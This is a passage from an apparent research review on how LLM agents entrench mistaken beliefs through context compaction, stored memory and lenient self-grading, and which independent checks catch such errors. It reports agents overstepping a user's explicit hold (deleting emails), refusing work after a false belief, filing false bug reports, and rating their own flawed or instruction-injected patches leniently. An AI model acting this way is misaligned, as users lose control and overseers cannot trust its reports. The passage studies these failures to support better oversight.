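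Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Haiku, changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences in one round, compared with Haiku's 29%. For scientific sentences, telling models to preserve meaning and certainty and invent nothing lowered the average share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%, and increases no longer outnumbered decreases. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the sentences, though the researchers have validated that measurement less thoroughly.

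*Possible or Definite?* (2026) finds a larger effect in clinical text. When models summarised or revised the text, roughly two in five of the findings they kept went from uncertain to definite. None of these texts are agents' notes, and people take unusual care over how they express uncertainty in radiology reports, so the rates may not apply to a coding agent's summary.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents through repeated compaction. The agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the first message, and the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from a change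 in the mix of models, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

The study also looked at 269 instructions that real users had given coding agents. Summaries lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what is needed to continue, and that an agent can continue without the rules, just not correctly. An agent can also continue with its plan if the summary omits that step 4 was a guess. It can usually recover its progress by rereading its files, which may be why models with the largest windows scored about the same however often compaction occurred. But it can't recover a doubt this way if the doubt was only in the context window.

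An agent may act differently when a summary of its context leaves out a qualification. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies at first. Its context is then replaced by a summary that omits this condition and describes the task as deleting emails. When the user says to continue, the agent deletes ten. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave agents either a summary or the full history at the same point in the same task. Agents given the summary more often kept working when they should have stopped.

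### Three runs

Google's technical report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon using screenshots and some data from the game's memory. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced its list of actions, while its goals stayed in the context. The initial error came from a later remake of the game, in which a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for tea. In the original, which the agent was playing, the guard wants a drink from a vending machine, and there is no tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly assumed it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

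The report calls false information in the goals and summaries "context poisoning". The model rereads this information at every step and may take a very long time to drop it. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticised the first one's play, but it read the same context, including the false goals. Giving the guard a bottle of water would have ended the search.

NDTV's *Google's AI Chatbot Panics When Playing Video Game Meant For Children* reports that the agent finished the game after 813 hours, and that a second attempt with an adjusted set-up took 406.5 hours. These times don't measure how many false goals the agent formed, and neither comes from a later model. The small drops for Gemini 3 Pro in the test by Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models are less prone to this, but that test used mathematics problems and lasted a single step.

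In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had been delivered before it arrived, and its attempt to restock the machine failed. The agent concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee of two dollars. Because its history now included the closure as an established fact, the agent interpreted the fee as theft, wrote to the FBI and refused to resume trading. If the agent had checked the stock again after the delivery, it would have found the goods.

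It is hard to tell from their scores whether current models still do this. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a successor benchmark extends the simulation to a full year, but that final results show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A model that ends the year with a healthy balance may have acted on a mistaken belief for some weeks.

The third case comes from AI Village, a public project of the group AI Digest in which several AI models work on shared goals, each with its own computer. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to set up an online T-shirt shop. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent reports a Publish button that did nothing, a drawing program that opened by itself, and then failures of its file directory, terminal, browser and email. According to an editor's note, most of these were the agent's own mistakes, in which it clicked in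 the wrong place or filled in fields incorrectly and then recorded a bug.

AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* reports that the agent once led the other models in a week of debugging that "documented" 26 bugs. The project's director told it that the problems were mainly user error. It accepted this and wrote in its memory that the failures it had catalogued came from its own mistakes. Then, on the last day of a chess tournament, it asked the help desk for assistance with "game-breaking bugs". The agent was also still misclicking, so it isn't clear how much its old bug records contributed to the new complaint.

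A log of where the agent actually clicked would have ended the loop, as would another agent pressing the same button successfully. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which lists a goal begun in November 2026, says that the agent retracts such claims only when someone shows it logs. The profile adds that some of the agent's difficulties with text input and the browser were real, which must have made the false reports more plausible. The model is now old, so its persistence is not evidence that newer models share the habit.

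### Signs in the trace

A reviewer who reads a decision trace can look for several signs of a loop:

- The agent's wording becomes more certain although no new tool result bears on the claim. "May be the parser" turns into "root cause", and all that came in between was more of the agent's own text.
- A hedge in one summary is missing from the next. This is easy to find by comparing successive summaries line by line, provided that the software stores them in readable form.
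- Each failure gets a new excuse and the plan stays the same. When a button, a directory, a terminal, a browser and an email program all seem to break for the same agent within weeks, the agent is the obvious common factor.
- The same status returns turn after turn without a fresh check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended with the work undone.
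- The agent finishes while conditions that it knows about remain unmet, as in the snooker case.

A sound run may also show any of these signs, since replies can be slow and browsers do break. The signs also tend to come late. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested several measures as early warnings, and even the most direct one detected trouble only after the model had fallen behind. In the Matplotlib run, the judges named a step eleven steps after the chance of success had collapsed. In a failed run on another software project, one of the judges found no mistake at all. It therefore helps reviewers to read back from a sign to the first sentence that states the claim.

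## How a loop forms through stored memory

A mistaken belief that exists only in an agent's context window is lost when the run ends, but one saved to a memory store can carry over to later runs. Suppose the agent that blamed the date parser for its missing rows saves the lesson "missing rows usually mean a parser fault". A month later, an agent working on a different import may read that line before looking at any data.

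An error can become a loop in two ways. A stored rule may shape what the agent does, and the record of those actions may later yield the same rule. Or the agent may approve its own wrong answer, store it, and copy it when a similar question comes up. Both require the agent to act on what it retrieves, and experiments suggest that agents do.

### Following stored examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that learn from stored examples, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieves one to four past cases with similar inputs. The more similar the stored input was to the new one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output, a pattern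 the researchers call experience-following.

That correlation is weak evidence on its own. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so even an agent with no memory would show some of it. In a further experiment with the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved cases the same but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the correct paths from early in the run, and the gap then widened if it stored everything it produced or everything that a language model approved. Only the content of the records differed, so wrong records were causing new errors, some of which then went into memory.

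The researchers also compared four policies for adding to memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that match the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

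Two of the agents did worse when they stored every result than when they stored none, although their memories grew from 100 or 180 records to more than 2,000. Storing only the results that a language model approved nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy but lowered the driving agent's. For the last row, the researchers used the answer key in place of a human reviewer, so it shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve.

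Inaccurate grades can also cause good records to be deleted. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting any record that had repeatedly led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model judged those results, but rose from 63.33% to 67.67% when they were checked against the answer key.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer models may copy their records less readily. The researchers found the same trends when the driving agent ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are also no longer recent.

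### A wrong rule that comes back

An error spreads by copying while the faulty record is still in the store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for how an error might return after someone has deleted that record.

In a constructed example, an agent in a text game about household chores has to heat an egg, and its memory contains the rule "search the cabinets before using an appliance". The microwave is in plain view, but the agent searches three cabinets before using it to heat the egg and complete the task. After several tasks like this, the agent reads through its successful traces to extract lessons. Every trace starts with a cabinet search, so it writes a new rule, "successful runs start with the cabinets".

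If a reviewer now deletes only the original rule, the new one remains. Even if the reviewer deletes both, the next round of lessons may produce the rule again from the remaining traces.

The outcome of each task is accurate in this example, since the egg was hot. But it shows only that the whole run succeeded, and the agent treats it as evidence for one step that contributed nothing. As with endpoint B, the agent's belief keeps it from running the one test that could correct that belief.

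Wang and colleagues compared agents with different kinds of memory. Trajectory memory holds the traces and outcomes of past runs, abstraction memory holds only the abstractions the agent has drawn from them, and joint memory holds both. The agents worked on three benchmarks: text-based household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not practised.

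After ten rounds, agents with trajectory memory succeeded on 53.5% of the test tasks, agents with abstraction memory on 49.0%, and agents with both on 49.3%. These figures average nine combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs of each. Abstraction memory did worse than trajectory memory in seven of the nine, and so did joint memory, though not in the same seven. Averaging the published results by model gives a more mixed picture:

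| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| All three | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

On average, every kind of memory beat having none. Joint memory barely helped the weakest model but helped the strongest one more than the other kinds did. Perhaps a stronger model is better at detecting when a stored rule doesn't fit the traces beside it, but the experiment did not test this.

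The gap between trajectories and abstractions also doesn't show that errors reproduced, because a rule can do worse than a trace by leaving out a detail the agent needed. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next either correct or incorrect skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The model completed 23% of the tasks without any skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. With only 30 tasks, that is about five more successes with correct skills and one fewer with incorrect ones. The test measures the immediate effect of a rule, so it cannot show whether a wrong rule recurs.

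To investigate that question, the researchers traced which rules the agent had in its context when it produced the traces behind each new rule. They counted a rule as suspect if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that this association does not establish a cause. A rule that the agent mostly retrieves on hard tasks will look harmful even if it is sound, and new rules drawn from those tasks may look harmful for the same reason. Error reproduction is therefore plausible and fits the available data, but the researchers did not follow a particular mistake from a rule into a trace and back into a new rule.

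Errors can also build up when an agent keeps rewriting its stored rules. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 43.2% for agents that rewrote their memory in place, 50.0% for agents that could only append to it, and 76.6% for agents that kept the raw traces. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had built its memory from, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain the decline. The paper attributes it to small errors of abstraction that accumulate because each rewrite builds on earlier ones.

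### When the agent grades its own answers

An agent in everyday use seldom has correct answers to check its work against, so it often decides for itself whether the work was good enough to learn from. A self-grade is the score an agent gives its own finished work. A grader's leniency is the probability that it marks a wrong answer as correct.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* measured how leniently models grade their own answers. It had models answer factual questions and grade themselves, then checked the answers and grades against the truth.

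| Model | Leniency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

The researchers' method for establishing the correct answers varied slightly between models, and they advise against using the figures to rank the models. But all three models approved a large share of their own mistakes.

The share of approved answers in memory that are wrong also depends on how often the agent fails. In one set of 300 stored answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model had approved 144, but only 15 of those were correct, so about nine in ten of the approved answers an agent retrieved from it would be wrong. (The 129 wrong approvals are at least 45% of all the wrong answers in the set, so the leniency of 0.31 presumably comes from a different or larger set.)

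A wrong answer with a good grade can do more damage than the same answer with a bad grade. The paper treats the influence of a record *i* as the product of two factors:

$$\text{influence}_i=\pi_i\times\tau(Q_i) \qquad (9)$$

Here π is the probability that the agent retrieves the record, *Q* is its stored score, and τ is how much the agent trusts a record with that score.

Retrieval matters when the software prefers records with high scores. Suppose the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a smaller *T* means a stronger preference for high scores. The store holds *R* correct records with a score of 1 and *W* wrong ones, which should have a score of 0 but have the inflated score *b*. Write *S*(*b*) for the wrong records' share of retrievals. With honest grading it would be *S*(0), so inflation multiplies it by

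$$\frac{S(b)}{S(0)},\qquad\text{where}\quad S(b)=\frac{W}{W+R\,e^{(1-b)/T}} \qquad (10)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 records are correct and 10 are wrong, with *T* at 0.5. Under honest grading, wrong records would make up 1.5% of retrievals. If the agent gives every wrong record a perfect score, they make up 10%, which is 6.75 times as many but the same as their share of the store. In this model, inflated scores remove the protection that honest scores would have provided, but they never give a wrong record an advantage over a correct one.

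Many agents retrieve records by similarity alone, so for them this factor is 1. The score can still have an effect if the agent sees it next to the record, in which case a wrong record's influence is multiplied by τ(*b*)/τ(0). If an agent follows 60% of the records marked correct and 20% of those marked incorrect (again invented numbers), marking a wrong record as correct triples its influence. When both effects operate, their factors multiply, and the two examples together would give a factor of about 20.

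To look for the effect of trust, the researchers tested an agent that answers questions by writing database queries, using the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases and saw whether it had graded each one correct. It failed 32% of the time when none of the four was a wrong answer it had graded correct, and 61% of the time when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.38.

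The slope was positive among easy, moderate and challenging questions (0.32, 0.40 and 0.34), so the result isn't just due to harder questions coming with worse records. But similar questions within a level can still share a specific difficulty. For example, if an oddly named column makes the agent fail on twenty similar questions, it will retrieve its earlier failures and fail again even if it ignores them.

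### The feedback model

To see where such a loop leads, *Memory Reward Inflation* describes it with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of approved memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate *e* starts at $e_0$ when no approved memory is wrong, and rises with *p*:

$$e(p)=\min(1,\ e_0+\kappa p) \qquad (11)$$

The memory effect κ is how much the error rate would rise if *p* went from 0 to 1. The agent then grades its new answers. It approves wrong ones with probability ℓ, its leniency, and correct ones with probability *s*. The wrong share of the newly approved answers is

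$$q(p)=\frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell+(1-e(p))\,s} \qquad (12)$$

This becomes the next value of *p*, and the cycle repeats. The values measured on BIRD are $e_0=0.32$, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90.

At the start, *p* is 0 and the agent gets 32% of its answers wrong. The wrong answers it approves make up 0.32 × 0.76 = 0.243 of all answers, and the correct answers it approves make up 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612. The wrong share of approved memory is therefore 0.243/0.855, or 0.28. This raises the next round's error rate to 0.32 + 0.38 × 0.28 = 0.43 and the wrong share to 0.39. The wrong share then rises to 0.43 and 0.44 in the following two rounds and settles at 0.45.

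Without feedback, κ would be 0 and the wrong share would stay at 0.28, but the researchers observed 0.42. The model replaces the whole approved memory in every round, whereas the BIRD agent only added to its memory, so the agent would approach the final level more slowly.

The match between 0.45 and 0.42 is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks, because all the numbers come from the same experiment. A line fitted by least squares always passes through the averages of its data. On average, 34% of the records the agent retrieved were wrong answers it had approved. At 34%, the line gives an error rate of about 0.45, close to the agent's actual rate of 0.46. Equation (12) converts an error rate of 0.46 into a wrong share of 0.42, whatever caused the errors. The numbers would agree about as well if the agent had ignored its memory and kept failing on the same kinds of questions.

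Better evidence comes from changing the memory and watching what the agent does. Its accuracy rose when the researchers lowered the scores of records that looked wrong and changed nothing else. Xiong and colleagues also used this method in their experiment with the corrected driving paths.

### Whether the damage runs away

The paper also claims that beyond a critical memory effect, the loop ends with every approved memory wrong. This does not happen at the values measured on BIRD, which the paper describes as stable.

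Total corruption lasts only if the agent gets every new answer wrong once all of its approved memories are wrong, because a single correct answer that it approves would bring the wrong share below 1. By equation (11), $e_0+\kappa$ must therefore be at least 1. With $e_0$ at 0.32, the memory effect $\kappa$ must be at least 0.68. The table gives the final wrong share for several strengths of the memory effect, with the other values as measured.

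| Memory effect κ | Final wrong share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.38 (measured) | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.68 or more | 1.00 |

With these values, the steady level remains stable and climbs to 1 as the memory effect grows, whereas in the theorem, the collapse happens because the steady level becomes unstable. The level climbs faster near the end, so an agent with a memory effect of 0.60 would do much worse than one with 0.50.

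With the effect as measured, the memory would partly recover even if every approved record were wrong. The agent would still get 30% of its next answers right, and the share of approved records that are wrong would fall to 0.66, then 0.53, 0.48 and 0.46, and settle at 0.45 again. It would not fall further because the agent keeps approving new mistakes. If a reviewer cleaned the whole store but left the grading unchanged, the share would rise back to the same level.

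The memory effect depends partly on how many records the agent reads. The researchers recalculated it as 0.15 when the agent read only the most similar record and 0.44 when it read the top eight. The error rate with clean memory fell from 0.41 with one record to 0.31 with eight. Reading more records seems to increase both the benefit of sound records and the harm from unsound ones. Even with eight records, the effect is well below the 0.69 it would reach if corrupted memory made the agent wrong every time.

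These thresholds apply to one agent on one benchmark, and the model assumes that the error rate rises linearly. An agent that copies its records more closely could have a much larger memory effect. The model also assumes that new correct answers keep arriving, so it doesn't cover an agent that stops trying an option, as in the endpoint B example.

### When self-graded memory helps

The BIRD agent did slightly better with a memory than without one, even though 42% of its approved memories were wrong. It answered 54.0% of the 1,534 questions correctly, compared with 52.4% without a memory, a difference of about 25 questions. The gain was similar in both runs, but the paper gives no margin of error for it. The gain may be partly because a wrong query can still show the agent which tables to use.

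On BIRD, however, an average of 34% of the retrieved records were wrong answers that the agent had approved. If the fitted line reflects cause and effect, that is close to the level, about 40%, at which memory stops being worth having.

A grade is useful if the agent approves correct answers much more often than wrong ones. On BIRD, the agent approved 90% of its correct answers and 76% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Overall, 54% of its answers were correct, compared with 58% of those it approved. The labels on its memories therefore carried very little information about which answers were correct.

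Other systems have gained more from memories they graded themselves. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds a store of short lessons from an agent's own runs. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then draws strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, and the agent retrieves relevant lessons for later tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%.

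The lessons also beat a system that stored traces, which reached 42.1%, 47.7% and 42.6% on WebArena. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. The competing system kept only successful traces, but this can't fully explain the difference, because lessons drawn only from successes still beat the stored traces by 46.5% to 40.6% on WebArena's shopping tasks. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Wang and colleagues' agents built up their memory over 500 practice attempts, while Ouyang and colleagues' agents learned during a single pass through the test tasks. An error that needs several rounds of rules and traces to become established has less chance to do so in one pass. Neither study separates these explanations, so it is too early to say that an agent should always store one kind of memory rather than the other.

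The judge in *ReasoningBank* was correct 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet the lessons raised success on those tasks from 39.0% to 49.7%. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of varying accuracy by flipping some of the true verdicts at random. The agent did about equally well with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and best with a perfect one.

Randomly flipping verdicts is a mild test, though, because a model's real grading errors may cluster on the questions it gets wrong. A model that misreads a question may answer it wrongly and then approve the answer because of the same misreading. The result with the real judge is more convincing, since its mistakes were not random. A lesson based on a wrong verdict may also do less harm than a stored answer would. For example, "Check the filters before reading the list" is reasonable advice even if the run that prompted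 it failed.

*Memory Reward Inflation* reconciles these results by proposing that self-graded memory helps when the answers that look right to the agent usually are right. That depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader approves 31% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If the agent gets 90% of its tasks right, only 4% of its approved memories will be wrong. If it gets 10% right, 76% will be wrong. The same agent can therefore build a sound memory from routine tasks and a misleading one from tasks at the limit of its ability, where it most needs reliable lessons.

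## Why the agent's own checks miss the loop, and which checks do not

An agent that approves many of its own mistakes needs another check on its work. Developers may ask it to look again, open a new session for the review, call a different model or run a test. How much each check helps depends on what the checker shares with the agent.

A checker that reads the same text as the agent can wrongly accept the same confident sentence in the notes. One that runs on the same model weights tends to rate the same wrong answers as plausible. One that has only the agent's evidence can't supply a fact missing from it. The table applies this to the constructed example of the nightly import, in which the agent blamed the date parser for missing rows without checking whether the parser lost any.

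| Checker | What it shares with the agent | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, later in the same session | Text, weights and evidence | Another look at the same reasoning |
| The same model in a new session, with the code and logs but not the notes | Weights and evidence | A reading that doesn't start from the diagnosis |
| A different model with the same code and logs | Evidence | Different habits and different gaps in knowledge |
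| A script that counts the rows entering and leaving the parser | None of these | The number of rows the parser loses |

A reviewer in a new session or on a different model still shares the agent's text if it is given the agent's notes. The Gemini critic in the Pokémon run read the player's false goals. Boucle's reviewer used the same model as the agent, but it compared the state file with raw data.

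### Why a loop looks like success from inside

Suppose the import agent reviews its diagnosis before the next nightly run. Its summary, plan and progress notes all list the date parser as the cause. The agent read each one before writing the next, so they would agree whether or not the parser was at fault.

The agent can no longer check its notes against their sources, because compaction removed the output that showed the latest file was smaller. A missing source doesn't stand out either, since most of the true statements in the summary have also lost their sources.

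The untried alternative leaves no trace in the log. Every entry may be accurate, as with endpoint B, so a reviewer who looks for mistakes may find none. To notice that nobody counted the rows, the reviewer has to think of a test the log doesn't mention.

The work appears to be going well, because the parser handles more odd dates every week and fewer rows go missing on nights when the file is small. If the agent writes "diagnosis reviewed and confirmed", that adds one more record in favour of the diagnosis, even though the review failed.

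### Errors in the model's own turn

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models lost accuracy when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model could fail this way because it lacks the knowledge needed to correct its reasoning, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't apply it.

To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the statement is that 1 + 1 = 3. A model that recovers from the user's error but not from the identical one in its own reply has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

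$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}} \qquad (13)$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The test uses planted errors, though, and a model's real errors are harder for it to detect. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had been able to catch at least that share all along. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, in which case attributing the mistakes to another source doesn't help.

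A related bias affects models that rate actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action when it appeared in a user's message in a new context and when it appeared in the model's own turn, as it does when an agent reviews what it has just done.

With code patches, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. Take one patch that passes its tests and one that fails. In a new context, the passing patch got the higher rating 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about which model gave these ratings.)

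Some of the shifts were much larger. In one setting, a model reviewing its own work was five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed harmful instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure was in its own turn. Ratings also shifted towards greater severity, but five to ten times less often.

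Telling the model who wrote the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The position of the action in the conversation mattered more, and in the coding tests, so did whether the model had actually produced it. The bias often disappeared when another model had written the code. A reviewer that gets excellent results on a fixed set of examples may therefore be much more lenient when it rates its own work.

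### What a new session removes, and what it loses

Khullar and colleagues report that the bias is relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. Their 99% figure also shows how good a review by the same model can be. Shared weights did little harm there because a patch and the code around it contain most of what a reviewer needs to judge the patch.

Other evidence that new sessions help is weaker than it first looked. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a reviewer in a new session found more errors than one in the session that had produced the work. Song, the same researcher, later reanalysed the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The reanalysis used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of errors a review finds with the share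 of its findings that are right. New sessions scored 28.6% and the original sessions 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

The comparison is confounded because reviewers in the original session could also see what the user had asked for. The errors were also planted, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that leniency was greatest towards a model's own mistakes. The small difference here therefore doesn't rule out a larger one for real errors.

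In Song's study, the session that ran the same-model reviews also wrote up their results. For one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run because it wasn't possible to confirm that these were unedited reviews. The other same-model results also lack raw output.

A second review in the same session seems to do little good and may do harm. *Cross-Context Review* found no evidence that it improved on a single review, and a follow-up that Song cites found that it produced 62% more false alarms and caught no more of the planted errors.

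A reviewer who starts afresh can also lose information that matters. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents. One document said that chat commands expire after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The design was clear and consistent, so only someone who had seen the drafting conversation could tell that it was wrong. The same model reviewed every document three times with that conversation and three times without it.

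| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision missing from the document | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| A conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| An error visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is a result of the study's design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. The other rows are more informative. The conversation made no difference for visible errors, but for missing decisions it supplied evidence that the document lacked.

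Repeating the review did not make up for the lost evidence. In 140 cases, two reviews without the conversation had both missed an omission. A third such review found it in 11 of those cases, while a review with the conversation found it in 121. Google's five-stage review procedure, which also used only the document, took five times as long as a single review and found somewhat fewer of the planted defects.

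These results don't show that an agent should review its work with its whole history in view. A separate session wrote the conversations, and the prompt only presented them as the reviewer's own, so the test barely measures leniency towards one's own output. The conversations also contained correct requirements, whereas the history of an agent in a loop is full of its own mistaken conclusions. A sensible compromise would be to give a fresh reviewer the user's instructions and the raw tool results but not the agent's summary of them, though neither study tested this.

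### A different model

Changing the model removes the shared weights but doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models may accept the same wrong answers. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

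Song's own experiment compared reviews by Claude with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Two Claude reviews both found 52.2% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. When a Claude review was paired with one by another model, this overlap was between 37% and 46%. The models therefore missed partly different errors, though the difference is modest.

One review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, scored lower than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the same session.

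### Two criteria for a checker

For stored memories, *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* directly tested which checkers can correct an agent's self-grades. Its two criteria are that the checker tracks the truth and that its errors are uncorrelated with the agent's. These are the first two requirements for an independent check.

Let *y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r* the agent's self-grade and *v* the checker's score. Their errors on answer *i* are

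$$b_i=r_i-y_i,\qquad d_i=v_i-y_i \qquad (14)$$

The criteria are a high correlation between *v* and *y* and a near-zero correlation between *d* and *b*. A checker can meet one without meeting the other. Random scores are useless even though they share no error with the self-grade. A good judge may be right more often than the agent and still approve the same mistakes the agent does.

To see why shared errors matter, suppose a correction moves each self-grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's score. Split the checker's error into a part that follows the agent's error and a part η that is uncorrelated with it, so that $d_i=\beta b_i+\eta_i$. The error left after the correction is

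$$(1-\alpha)b_i+\alpha d_i=\bigl(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\bigr)b_i+\alpha\eta_i \qquad (15)$$

If β is 1, the first term is just $b_i$, whatever the size of the correction. The agent's error remains in full and the correction adds the checker's noise to it. For β below 1, the largest share of the variance in the agent's errors that the correction can remove is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)} \qquad (16)$$

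For example, if η has the same variance as *b*, a checker with β = 0 can remove half of the variance of *b*, one with β = 0.5 can remove a fifth, and one with β = 1 can remove none. The paper's formula allows some improvement whenever β is below 1, which is a weaker condition than the uncorrelated errors the paper calls necessary for correcting a memory.

The researchers applied both criteria to 300 answers to factual questions, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had both written and graded. They also used each checker to lower suspect grades, then measured how well the grades correlated with the truth. The correlation was 0.22 before any correction.

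| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Grades' correlation with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
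| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

When Haiku answered again as a check, its errors differed from those in its grades, but the new answers were little help in identifying which answers were correct. The adversarial judge was somewhat better at identifying correct answers, though it shared more of Haiku's errors. Among the OpenAI judges, the stronger ones recognised correct answers better, but their errors were more similar to Haiku's than the weakest judge's were. GPT-5.4-nano made the grades worse.

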